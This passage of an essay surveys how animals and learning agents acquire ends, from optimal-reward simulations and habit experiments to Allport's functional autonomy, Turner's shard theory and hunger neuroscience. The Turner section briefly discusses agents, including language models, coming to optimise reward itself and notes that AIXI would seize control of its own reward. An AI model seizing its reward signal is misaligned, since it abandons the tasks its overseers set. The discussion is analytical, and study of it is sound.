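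Experiments show that an animal may inherit a readiness to learn a fear instead of the fear itself. Monkeys are not born afraid of snakes, but they quickly learn to fear them after watching another monkey react fearfully to one. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers in the same way.

Both models explain why selection would add a liking for food to a wish for descendants, but not why the wish itself would be missing. Samuelson and Swinkels's animal always places some value on breeding, and Rayo and Robson's stops caring about offspring only when its own information is worthless. Yet most animals show no sign of wanting descendants. The small-sample argument helps explain this, because an animal has too few offspring to learn from. An animal with no concept of a grandchild also can't want one. Tooby and Cosmides doubted that any computational system could have maximising fitness as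 its goal. That seems too strong, because the planning forager had that goal and pursued it with a one-line formula, though only in a world simple enough for such a formula to be true.

### Searching for the best reward

With simulated animals, researchers can try out thousands of built-in ends and count the results. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the task as follows. Take a particular learning agent A, a set R of possible reward functions, and a range of environments in which the agent might find itself. The optimal reward function is

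r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in R

Here h is the life history that results when A learns from the reward function r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The expectation averages over environments and chance events within each life. The search compares reward functions only by their expected fitness, while the agent learns only from r.

R includes reward functions that simply reward fitness, so by definition its best member can never do worse than these functions. The experiments therefore mainly show how large the advantage is and what the best reward functions reward.

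In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves its hunger for one step. Drinking relieves its thirst for about ten steps on average, and a thirsty animal can't eat. Fitness is the number of steps on which the animal isn't hungry, so drinking doesn't directly add to it. The animal learns by Q-learning, a standard method that uses trial and error to estimate how much future reward each action will bring in each state. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

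Many of these reward functions did better than the best fitness-based one, which depended only on whether the animal was hungry. All of those that did better gave a hungry animal less reward if it was also thirsty. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Performance fell quickly as the penalty moved away from this figure. Some reward functions rewarded relief from thirst so much that the animal drank more than it needed to and ate too seldom.

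Fitness in this experiment is feeding, so thirst has the role that hunger has in nature. It matters only because it prevents feeding, but the animal does best if thirst is bad in itself. An animal with enough time could learn that water leads to food. Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough for a capable learner with a very long life in an unchanging world. An animal with a shorter life does better if each drink is rewarded immediately.

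The Boxes experiment replaces food and water with two boxes. A closed box always contains food, which escapes unless the animal eats it on the step after opening the box. Of the 54,000 reward functions tested, the best gave a hungry animal a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 when it had just opened a box, and slightly less than zero in other hungry states. In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function again favoured opening boxes over other hungry states, so the animal spent half its life opening empty boxes and was ready when the food arrived. An animal with a fitness-based reward could only start learning then that boxes lead to food. As with thirst, the liking could be too strong. Some reward functions made animals open boxes even more often, but those animals didn't take the time to eat.

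Real animals also seem to enjoy activities of this kind. Monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward, and hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. Two findings count against an influential older theory that animals learn to like such activities because they have led to food or other bodily comforts. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn this. Animals also keep finding exploration rewarding when it is no longer paired with food, whereas a learned reward would normally lose its appeal. This evidence supports the selection account more strongly than the simulations do, because it concerns what real animals like.

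In the Foraging experiment, a bird searches for a worm at the end of one of three dead-end corridors. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it. It plans its route carefully, but its faulty model of the world takes no account of where it has already looked. Each life lasts 10,000 steps, and the table gives averages over 200 simulated environments.

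| What the bird finds rewarding | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|
| Eating | 1.086 |
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 60.51 |
| Eating, and actions it has not taken recently | 408.70 |

The bird with the fitness-based reward expects worms where it has found them before. It usually gets stuck and eats about one worm in its life. A bird that moves at random eats more than fifty times as many. The best reward function puts a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions that the bird has not taken recently in the same situation. A bird with this reward plans from an equally faulty model, but the reward for novelty keeps it moving from one corridor to the next.

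### Do better agents need fewer built-in ends?

If built-in ends make up for an agent's weaknesses, they should matter less as the agent improves. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this in the same corridors with a bird that could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With no planning, the bird acted at random whatever the reward, so a liking for novelty made no difference. With eight steps or more, it could plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and rewarding only eating already worked best. Between these extremes, a liking for novelty helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

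The economic models similarly predict that selection builds in weaker ends when the individual knows more. In Rayo and Robson's formula, the weight on the built-in term shrinks as the individual's own information becomes more precise. Samuelson and Swinkels compare two situations in which eating has the same average benefit and the animal always sees the exact benefit. The best built-in liking for food is 1/8 in the situation where the benefit varies widely from day to day, because seeing it is more useful there, and 3/8 in the other. More learning time should have the same effect, since an animal that lived long enough in the Hungry-Thirsty world would discover the use of water for itself.

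This tendency has exceptions. The planning experiment shows that an agent may need some ability before a built-in end can help it at all. Samuelson and Swinkels also construct a case in which the animal should have a built-in aversion to an option it has relatively good information about, but no built-in feeling about another where its information is less useful. Its errors in the second situation happen to cancel out when it is undecided.

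The prediction is also about what selection would favour over many generations. An individual doesn't lose an inherited liking by learning more, and the animal in the earlier table that knew its true chances did worse because it had such a liking. A person who understands where an urge comes from can still treat it as evidence. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that a pregnant woman has some reason to trust her cravings even if she can't explain them, but that people have good reason to resist the urge to put on twenty pounds before winter, since starvation is now much less likely.

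A built-in end usually works less well than the ability it replaces. When Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again, a bird with the best reward function found about 0.075 worms per step, while a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked and planned accordingly found about 0.115.

All the simulated worlds are tiny, and the researchers made design choices that favored the results. They included novelty among the possible rewards because they expected it to be useful, and they set how quickly the boxes closed so that running between the two would be worthwhile. They found the best reward functions by testing large numbers of them, without simulating mutation or competition. The experiments therefore show which built-in ends would serve a simple learner well, but not whether natural selection would arrive at them. A narrow peak like the one for thirst might be hard to find, though in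 Samuelson and Swinkels's model small mutations are enough to reach the best liking.

Sorg and colleagues did test a task they hadn't designed, in which a learner has to swing up a two-jointed arm. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip helped at every setting of the learner except the coarsest. They also found that a reward function tuned for one of their grid worlds worked almost as well in another, where the learner got more than twice as much food with it as with a fitness-based reward. This is some evidence that good built-in ends can suit more than one environment, although a reward found by search may still fail when a new environment offers a shortcut.

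The experiments also don't show that selection produces an animal that wants water. The search selects only rewards, and the learner, like the corridor robot, may come to want something else, such as being in the corner where it drinks.

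## Subgoals that become ends through learning

Most people want some things that natural selection can't have built in, such as the success of a particular football club or a return to the town where they grew up. They also rarely come to want these things through reasoning. According to the learning account, people acquire such ends during their lives, after first wanting the same things as means to something else.

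This explains why people who inherit much the same appetites come to want such different things. But animals also unlearn, which poses a difficulty. If a rat can learn that a lever brings food, it can also learn that the lever has stopped bringing food, and the lever should then lose its appeal.

### How a signal comes to be worth seeking

Something an animal wasn't born wanting can become rewarding because it regularly comes before something the animal does want. Psychologists call this secondary reinforcement. For example, a hungry rat that has often heard a click just before food arrives may learn to do something new merely to hear the click.

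Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, shows how this can happen. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of the value of each situation, and corrects it after every step:

V(now) ← V(now) + α × [r + V(next) − V(now)]

Here r is the reward on that step, V(next) is the estimate for the situation that follows, and α is the learning rate. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than the learner expected. (A fuller version gives less weight to later rewards.)

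Suppose a rat sees a lamp come on, hears a tone, hears a click, and then eats a pellet, which gives a reward of 10. All estimates start at zero, and α is 0.5. On the first trial, only the click leads straight to a reward, so its estimate rises by 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. On the second trial, the tone leads to a click that is now worth 5, so the tone's estimate rises by 0.5 × (5 − 0) = 2.5. On the third trial, the lamp leads to a tone worth 2.5, so the lamp's estimate rises to 1.25.

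| Trials so far | Lamp | Tone | Click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with food | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 with food | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 with food | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |
| Very many with food | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Then 1 without food | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Then 2 without food | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Then 3 without food | 8.75 | 5 | 1.25 |

The lamp never comes directly before food, but after three meals the rat already expects some reward when the lamp lights. It would therefore have a reason to press a lever that turned on the lamp.

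When the food stops, the estimates fall in the order they rose. The click loses half its value on each trial. The tone starts to lose value one trial later and the lamp two trials later, so for a while the rat would still work to turn on a lamp that no longer leads to food. Eventually all three estimates return to zero. In this model, the lamp remains a means because it has value but never any reward of its own. An observer who watched only the first few trials without food might still take it for an end.

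Some rats, called sign-trackers, pursue a signal that food is coming. If a lever slides into the cage shortly before food arrives, they approach and handle it, although the food comes whatever they do. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (2020) reports an experiment in which sign-trackers ate their fill of the food and then saw the lever again. After limited training, being full made no clear difference to how much they approached the lever. After extended training, they approached it less when they were full. The effect was small, but if repetition turned signals into ends, fullness should have mattered less after extended training.

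### Rats that keep pressing

The best-known evidence that repetition makes behaviour independent of its purpose comes from lever-pressing experiments. In 1982 the psychologist C. D. Adams reported that briefly trained rats pressed less after their food was devalued, meaning they had been put off it, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. Many laboratories have since found the same. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), for example, briefly trained mice pressed the lever that had produced the devalued food less, but not the other lever. Mice with long training did not make this adjustment.

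Temporal-difference learning may explain this. A rat usually learns to dislike the pellets in a cage without a lever, so its stored estimate of the value of pressing does not change. A rat that relies on this estimate will keep pressing, while one that thinks ahead from the lever to the pellet and then to the sickness will stop. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) models when an animal uses each method. Thinking ahead is more accurate but takes time, which is worthwhile while the stored estimates are still unreliable. After long practice, the animal gains little from it.

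Anthony Dickinson, who developed the devaluation test with Adams, proposed in 1985 that long training produces habits indirectly, by reducing the animal's experience of how its rate of responding affects the reward. At first a rat presses irregularly and experiences that more pressing brings more food. After long practice it presses at a steady rate, so it no longer sees what happens when it presses less, and its behaviour stops depending on the result. This predicts that habits should form more easily on an interval schedule, where the first press after a certain wait earns food and extra presses earn nothing, than on a ratio schedule, where food comes after a number of presses and faster pressing always brings it sooner.

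Ratio schedules seem to keep rats from forming habits. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that overtrained rats remained sensitive to devaluation, and that their control over pressing appeared to grow with practice. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) reported that rats that had worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule for at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it when they had just had some.

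Other results fit Dickinson's proposal less well:

- In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats had a lever that slid into the cage at the start of each trial. They were sensitive to devaluation after one session but not after six. Ten rats that could press freely on a ratio schedule were still sensitive after 43 sessions. A sudden cue may therefore matter more than practice.
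- In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), all the rats were on interval schedules. Those that could earn food about every 15 seconds became insensitive to devaluation, and those that had to wait about 90 seconds did not.
- In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats ignored devaluation after 2 or 8 sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 15 more. The early insensitivity can't be a habit worn in by practice.

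Some overtrained rats may not have realised how little they would enjoy the food. In one series of experiments, researchers trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them when they were full. Being full made no difference unless the rats had already eaten the pellets on a full stomach and learned that they were less good that way. After long training, a short experience of eating them while full no longer had any effect, but a longer one did. The short experience stopped working because the rats had eaten so many pellets while hungry, not because they had pressed so many times.

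### People under the same test

It has proved much harder to produce habits in people by overtraining them. In the one clear success, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, 31 participants pressed keys for snacks. After one day of training, participants pressed less for a snack they had just eaten a lot of, but after three days of training, eating a lot of a snack did not reduce how much they pressed for it.

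De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce an effect of this kind, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal on the same side. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students. If practice had formed a habit, the group that practised more should have kept pressing the useless pedal more than the other group, but it did not. Two of the other attempts closely copied the snack experiment.

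Two later teams also failed to repeat Tricomi's result, although one used a brain scanner, as the original had. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also compared one and three days of training in their experiment with money. After one day, 31 of 55 students clearly cut their responses once an outcome started to cost them money. After three days, 40 of 52 did, whereas a growing habit would have lowered the share.

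People seem to form habits in the laboratory but usually suppress them if they have time. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), participants had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those who had overtrained on one set favoured it when they answered within about a second. This bias almost disappeared when they took 2.5 to 3 seconds, so such habits are a weak basis for a theory of what people ultimately want.

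### Does a habit have an end?

A cue can trigger a rat's habitual movement without the rat trying to achieve anything, so even a strong habit differs from a terminal goal.

In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats that had earlier received amphetamine, which speeds up habit formation, kept pressing a lever for food after the food had been paired with nausea. They went to the food tray less often than rats whose food was still good, so they evidently didn't want the food they were pressing for. When presses started to produce the food again, rats that had received only saline injections before their lever training sessions pressed less, which suggests that the consequences could still weaken the habit, but only once the rats experienced them directly.

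This doesn't prove that pressing wasn't enjoyable. But if it had become an end, the rats should go out of their way to press, for example by learning a new route to a lever in another cage. Similarly, a man who absent-mindedly reaches for cigarettes in his shirt pocket has a habit, but if he has run out and looks for something else to hold and light, he has probably come to want the ritual itself. Habits are therefore poor evidence for the learning account, which requires cases where people still want a thing when nothing around them prompts it.

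### The sailor who became a banker

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, thought adult life was full of subgoals that had become ends. In one of his examples, a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living is now a wealthy banker, but he still longs for the sea, and the longing may grow. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up devoted to the subject for life. A good workman can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when careful work costs him money.

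Allport argued against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few instincts, such as sex or self-assertion. He agreed that motives have a history that may go back to infancy, but thought their origins need not sustain them now, just as a seed no longer feeds the tree that grew from it. He called this independence functional autonomy.

His evidence includes habits as well as ends. He cites rats that kept performing a learned routine after they were full, which is now the standard sign of a habit. In another experiment he cites, a researcher twice painted rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid. A month after the experiment began, no irritation was visible under a microscope, but the rats still cleaned their ears far more than other rats did. Neither case shows that the animals wanted anything. The sailor is a better example of an end because he misses the sea when he is nowhere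 near it.

But the sailor has passed only one devaluation test. He no longer needs the sea for his wages, though he may still want it for company, adventure or an escape from the bank. The workman, too, may do good work to avoid feeling ashamed of bad work, even if nobody else would notice it.

Allport expected behaviourists to object that ordinary conditioning could explain his cases. For example, a man who has always fished in fine June weather might want to go fishing whenever the barometer in his city home rises. Allport replied that this explanation leaves too much to chance, because people with a strong interest seek out whatever supports it and overcome obstacles.

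Allport took an objection by the psychologist William McDougall more seriously. If a means could acquire a driving force through practice, the skills we have practised most, such as walking and dressing, should drive us hardest. Yet most people walk to get somewhere. Allport answered that only unfinished skills have this force. A child learning to walk and a person learning to drive both do it for its own sake, and they lose the urge once the skill is automatic. Science, art and love can motivate people for life because nobody finishes them. This is plausible, but Allport admits in a footnote that some people enjoy walking or talking for its own sake long after mastering it. His answer also makes the theory hard to test, since any interest that fades can count as finished and any that lasts as unfinished.

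Functional autonomy also doesn't predict which means will become ends. Many people do the same job for decades without growing to love it, and many come to love an activity after trying it once for no further purpose.

Allport knew that learned responses normally fade, as when a dog stops salivating at a bell because food never follows. But he thought human motives were often different, and mentioned people who acquire a lifelong phobia from one shock. The learning rule can explain some of these cases without autonomy, because an estimate changes only when the learner meets the situation again. A man terrified of locomotives stays away from them, so he never has the experiences that would correct his fear. A miser who doesn't spend his money never finds out that it no longer makes him happier. In other cases, learning may introduce people to an end without creating it. The interest may last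 because the activity is rewarding in itself, perhaps because it offers the kind of novelty that selection has made animals enjoy.

### Goals built on other goals

Some people conclude, more radically, that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is itself confused. They compare goals to a plant's genes, none of which is terminal in the sense of being passed on for its own sake rather than because it helps the plant reproduce. The genes for chlorophyll can look terminal, because they hardly ever change while other genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on. But they stay the same because they evolved early, and so many later genes depend on them that almost any change would do damage.

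On this view, human values grow in a similar way. A child starts with a few values and finds strategies for achieving them. These strategies become entrenched, and the child develops further strategies to serve those. A girl might work hard at school to please her parents, come to care about her marks, and choose a career that suits someone who cares about marks. By then her concern for achievement would be very hard to remove, though it began as a means of pleasing her parents. We could describe her completely by saying which of her goals override which others and how easily each could be replaced, without calling any of them terminal.

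One reply is that some goals are plainly ends. People want chocolate for its taste and most want to stay alive, and they didn't adopt these goals as strategies for anything. Chocolate is a particularly clear case because many people want it even though health gives them an instrumental reason not to eat it.

The reply also points out that instrumental goals depend on beliefs, which can be false. Someone who eats spinach only for health is making a mistake if it is unhealthy, while someone who likes spinach can't be mistaken in the same way. Describing goals only by their strength and how hard they are to replace would miss this difference. A person could have an instrumental goal that is almost impossible to give up, such as earning money, and a terminal goal that is easy to give up, such as an idle wish to see a film.

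I would keep the distinction for this reason, but the comparison with genes does correct the common view that every goal serves a few fixed ones at the top. A company is perhaps a better comparison than a plant. Its founders hire people to help them, those people hire others, and the founders can usually dismiss anyone who stops being useful. But some employees become very hard to remove, and a large staff may eventually change the company's purpose. Many founders would prevent that change if they could do so without any downside.

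### What reward does to a learner

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alexander Turner, who helped prove the theorems on power-seeking, argues that reward shapes what an agent comes to want but usually isn't what the agent wants.

Suppose someone eats pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it will be fun to see my friends". Next time, the person is more likely to think and act the same way. Thoughts about reward become stronger only if the person was having them. Someone who sat down thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" might gradually come to care about reward itself.

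Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot learns routines for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later it becomes clever enough to understand what the button does, and considers pressing it. Turner thinks it would probably decide not to, because pressing the button would train it to do so again, and it would then stop putting rubbish away, which it now cares about doing. He thinks most people avoid a life of artificial pleasure for the same reason, since they have come to care about things like their dogs.

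This became part of what Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope call shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. One shard might pull a person towards friends and another towards food, and what the person does depends on which shards are active and how strong they are. Shard theory is close to Allport's picture of many independent motives, but adds an account of how each one forms.

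Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, even though it selects agents that get a lot of it. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If the agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that wants to reach red objects will do as well as one that wants reward. He adds that evolution selected for fitness without producing animals that want fitness.

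This answer shows that an agent won't necessarily want reward, but it also makes it harder to predict what the agent will want instead. If the robot always works in a blue room, reward could in principle teach it to value blue walls. Turner uses this example to ask why we should expect the robot to care about reward in particular, but the same question applies to rubbish.

### Agents that know about their reward

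Turner's claim is strongest for an agent that has no idea what reward is while it is learning. He proposes a test for the opposite kind of agent, which he calls a reward optimizer. Given the choice, a reward optimizer would reliably take reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

Some agents would pass this test because of how they are built. Suppose the corridor robot runs a program that predicts how much reward each route will bring and chooses the route with the highest total. If we move the 10 points from the prize to an empty square and update the robot's predictions, it will go to the empty square. AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that chooses whichever actions it expects to bring the most reward, would also follow the points. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its own reward, but doubts that real training produces agents like AIXI.

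He also discusses value iteration, a method that starts with a table of every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to those that lead to it, much as value passed from the click to the tone. If a drug on the other side of the world carried a huge reward, an agent using this method would eventually go there to take it. Real learners have no such table and learn from what they have tried, so someone who has never taken cocaine hasn't had the chance to learn from its reward.

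In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to methods that directly adjust how likely an agent is to take each action, without a model of what its actions lead to. This is a large restriction, because people often predict how things will feel and choose accordingly. Turner suspects that most people, unless they were really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He isn't sure pleasure and reward are the same thing in the brain, but the example suggests that people care about at least some of the feelings that come with reward, as well as about pizza and friends.

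Turner had argued that an agent would learn to care about its tasks before it had any concept of reward, so thoughts about seeking reward would come too late to become its main motive. He no longer applies this argument to language models, because they learn a great deal about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. If such a model already thinks about how to get a high reward, training could strengthen that thought like any other. Turner now considers this more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one.

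## What an animal is after when it eats

A rat that eats might want the taste, the energy in the food, relief from hunger, or the offspring that eating will help it have. These usually come together, but experimenters can separate some of them by giving the rat sweetness without energy or energy without sweetness, or by making it hungry when it doesn't need food.

### Sweetness and calories apart

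Saccharin tastes sweet but passes through the body unchanged and supplies no energy. In 1950 the psychologists Sheffield and Roby reported that hungry rats would work for it anyway. This counted against the leading theory of the time, drive reduction, which held that things are rewarding because they relieve a bodily need.

Rats seem to inherit a liking for sweetness as a built-in end. A defender of the theory could reply that they learn to like it because it usually comes with food, as they learn to like a click that comes before a pellet. But a learned reward should lose its appeal once the food stops coming. Sheffield and Roby's rats showed no such loss, and in a later experiment, rats that received saccharin for 165 days in a row kept their preference for it.

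A liking for sweetness can even compete with the need for food. In 1967 Valenstein found that well-fed rats preferred a 3% glucose solution to saccharin, but rats on restricted food for 30 days preferred the saccharin. An animal that wanted energy, or offspring, would have chosen the glucose. Valenstein noted that this doesn't always happen, but that when it does, rats may starve unnecessarily. The rats also drank some glucose every day, so sweetness still partly predicted calories for them.

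Sweetness without calories is a weaker reward than sugar. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* that taste alone was enough to make animals prefer a drink and consume more of it. But animals worked harder over time only when they were working for sucrose, not for taste alone.

Calories can also be rewarding without sweetness. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied mice that lacked the cellular machinery for tasting sweetness. When offered plain water and sugar water, these mice preferred the sugar water within about ten minutes, according to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*. Normal mice also preferred water containing sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, but the mice that couldn't taste sweetness never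 did, so they were evidently responding to the calories in sugar and not to any remaining taste. Sugar also raised these mice's level of dopamine, a chemical messenger central to the brain's reward system.

Calories can make an animal like a new flavour too. In a 1968 experiment, Garvin Holman let hungry rats drink a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes, then immediately pumped liquid food into their stomachs (described in Sclafani, 2016, *Ingestive Classics*). The rats learned to prefer that flavour, although the drink contained no calories.

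The experiments show that rodents have evolved at least two separate rewards, one for sweetness and one for calories, and that they learn to like new things associated with these rewards. This doesn't mean that the animals want energy, since a mouse that can't taste sweetness may simply have come to want what is in a particular bottle.

### Hunger neurons

To test whether an animal eats to relieve hunger, researchers can study AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. These neurons become active when the body is short of energy. When researchers switch them on artificially, mice that have just eaten their fill start eating voraciously.

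Hunger seems to be unpleasant. Betley and colleagues (2015) found in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* that mice avoided activation of hunger neurons. The mice also learned to prefer flavours and places they had encountered while the researchers silenced these neurons. So a mouse could learn to seek food because eating makes an unpleasant feeling stop.

But the feeling may stop too early. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when they are active, and recorded the light through an optical fibre. Ten mice fasted overnight and then received a pellet of chow. Within five minutes, the signal fell by 37%, and on average 96% of the change came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size produced no fall.

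The researchers varied what the mice could see, smell and reach:

| What the mouse received | State of the mouse | Change in hunger-neuron signal |
|---|---|---|
| Chow | Fasted | −37% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | Fasted | −54% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter in a cage, out of reach | Fasted | −39% after 2 minutes |
| Peanut butter it could only smell | Fasted | −12% after 1 minute, gone within 8 |
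| Chow | Fed | No clear change |
| Peanut butter | Fed | −24% after 5 minutes |

The sight of food is enough to quiet these neurons, but Chen and colleagues suggest that a mouse still eats because the relief is temporary. When they took the chow away after two minutes, the neurons became active again over the next several minutes. A mouse could learn that hunger comes back if it finds food and doesn't eat it. This fits the 2017 finding in *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* that the sight and smell of food quiet the neurons briefly, while calories quiet them more slowly and for longer.

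*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* proposes instead that hunger makes food more attractive for some time after activity in these neurons has fallen, so the mouse eats because the food is good, not to escape something unpleasant. The researchers stimulated the neurons before food was available and stopped before the mice ate. The mice came to prefer the food that followed the stimulation, and after a single trial they overate it. Both explanations may be right, since activity in these neurons could be unpleasant when there is no food and make eating more rewarding when there is. A 2021 review, *Obesity*, describes the question as still controversial.

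AgRP neurons are only part of the system. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that adult mice starve if researchers destroy these neurons, but mice that lose them as newborns go on to eat almost normally. Apparently a young brain can develop another way to drive eating. According to *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025), food odours also act through a separate route, activating neurons in the medial septum that reduce eating. The smell of food can therefore start to make a mouse feel full before it has eaten anything.

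### One meal in numbers

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived the theory of drive reduction in mathematical form. Their model starts from set points, the levels at which the body works best, such as a certain temperature or amount of glucose. An animal's drive is its distance from these set points, and the reward from eating is the resulting fall in drive.

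Let e be how far an animal's energy is from its set point, and w how far its water is. One version of the formula for drive is

D = √(e⁴ + w⁴)

The fourth power and the square root are adjustable, but the power must be larger than the root for the model to match how animals behave. For an animal that has enough water, the formula reduces to D = e².

Suppose such a mouse is four units short of energy and each bite supplies one unit. Its drive starts at 16. The first bite reduces the shortage to three and the drive to 9, so the reward is 7. The last column of the table shows the reward from a very tasty food. Keramati and Gutkin represent its extra appeal by adding a fixed amount, here 4, to the reward for every bite.

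| Bite | Drive before | Drive after | Reward from plain food | Reward from tasty food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 9 | −5 | −1 |

The mouse stops after four bites of plain food because a fifth would take it past its set point, but it eats six bites of the tasty food and ends up two units above the set point. If the mouse is also four units short of water, the first bite of plain food is worth about 4.3 instead of 7, which matches evidence that one strong need reduces the appeal of things that satisfy another.

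The model also explains why animals act before a need arises, which was a problem for the older theory. In one experiment, a distinctive cue preceded rats' daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the injections lowered their temperature less and less. On the ninth day, the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. In the model, this is rewarding because it prevents a larger deviation later.

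### What the proof shows

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal seeking this kind of reward will also keep its body as close as possible to its set points. They assume that the animal discounts the future, so that a reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ as much. Call the starting drive D₀ and the drive after each step D₁, D₂ and so on. Each reward is the difference between one drive and the next. When we add up the discounted rewards over a path that ends at the set point, the terms rearrange to give

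total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it can get more reward only by making the bracketed term smaller. That term adds up the drive over time, with more weight on the near future. Getting the most reward is therefore the same task as spending the least time far from the set point.

Suppose γ is 0.9 in the meal of plain food. The bracket is 9 + 3.6 + 0.81 + 0 = 13.41, so the total reward is 16 − 1.34, or about 14.7. If the mouse waits one step before its first bite, the total drops to about 13.2. Without discounting (γ = 1), the total would be 16 in both cases, so the mouse would have no reason to eat now instead of later.

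Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay healthy, but that conclusion follows from their decision to reward changes in drive. If the mouse instead received a penalty at every step equal to its current drive, its total penalty would be 14 if it ate promptly and 30 if it waited, so it would have a reason to eat at once even without discounting.

The proof also doesn't show which of the two the animal wants. A mouse that cares only about reward and a mouse that cares only about its energy level would behave identically unless they misjudged what food would do for them. In the model, an animal estimates the benefit of food from its taste and smell, because digestion takes too long. If a sip of saccharin tastes as though it supplies one unit of energy, a mouse four units short will expect a reward of 7 from it. The sip supplies nothing, so the mouse is still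 four units short and expects the same reward from the next sip.

An older experiment with water supports the idea that reward depends on an animal sensing what it takes in. Thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for a drink. The key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water either into the mouth or straight into the stomach. Birds that got the water by mouth switched to the yellow key, but birds that got it in the stomach never did. Water in the stomach still quenched thirst. When birds received part of their water by each route, they stopped after the same total amount regardless of route.

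The sweet-blind mice are harder to explain with the model. They couldn't taste the sugar, so at first they had no obvious reason to expect it to help, but they learned to prefer it anyway. Some signal after swallowing must itself be rewarding, or at least correct the animal's estimate. Keramati and Gutkin allow for this kind of learning but don't explain how it happens. If the correction were complete, the rats would have learned that saccharin is useless.

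### What a hungry rat has to learn

In the version of the model that plans ahead, the animal predicts what food an action will bring and calculates what that food is worth to it in its current state. A rat that becomes hungry should therefore immediately value food more.

Experiments by Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson suggest that hunger alone doesn't make an animal work harder for a particular food. Rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for a food. They were then made hungry and allowed to press the lever, but no food was delivered. Hunger made them press more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. The other rats had learned that the lever produced the food, and their bodies needed it, but they pressed no more than before. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning, because the animal has to learn from experience how good a food is in a particular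 state. Fullness works similarly, since rats had to eat pellets on a full stomach before fullness could reduce their pressing.

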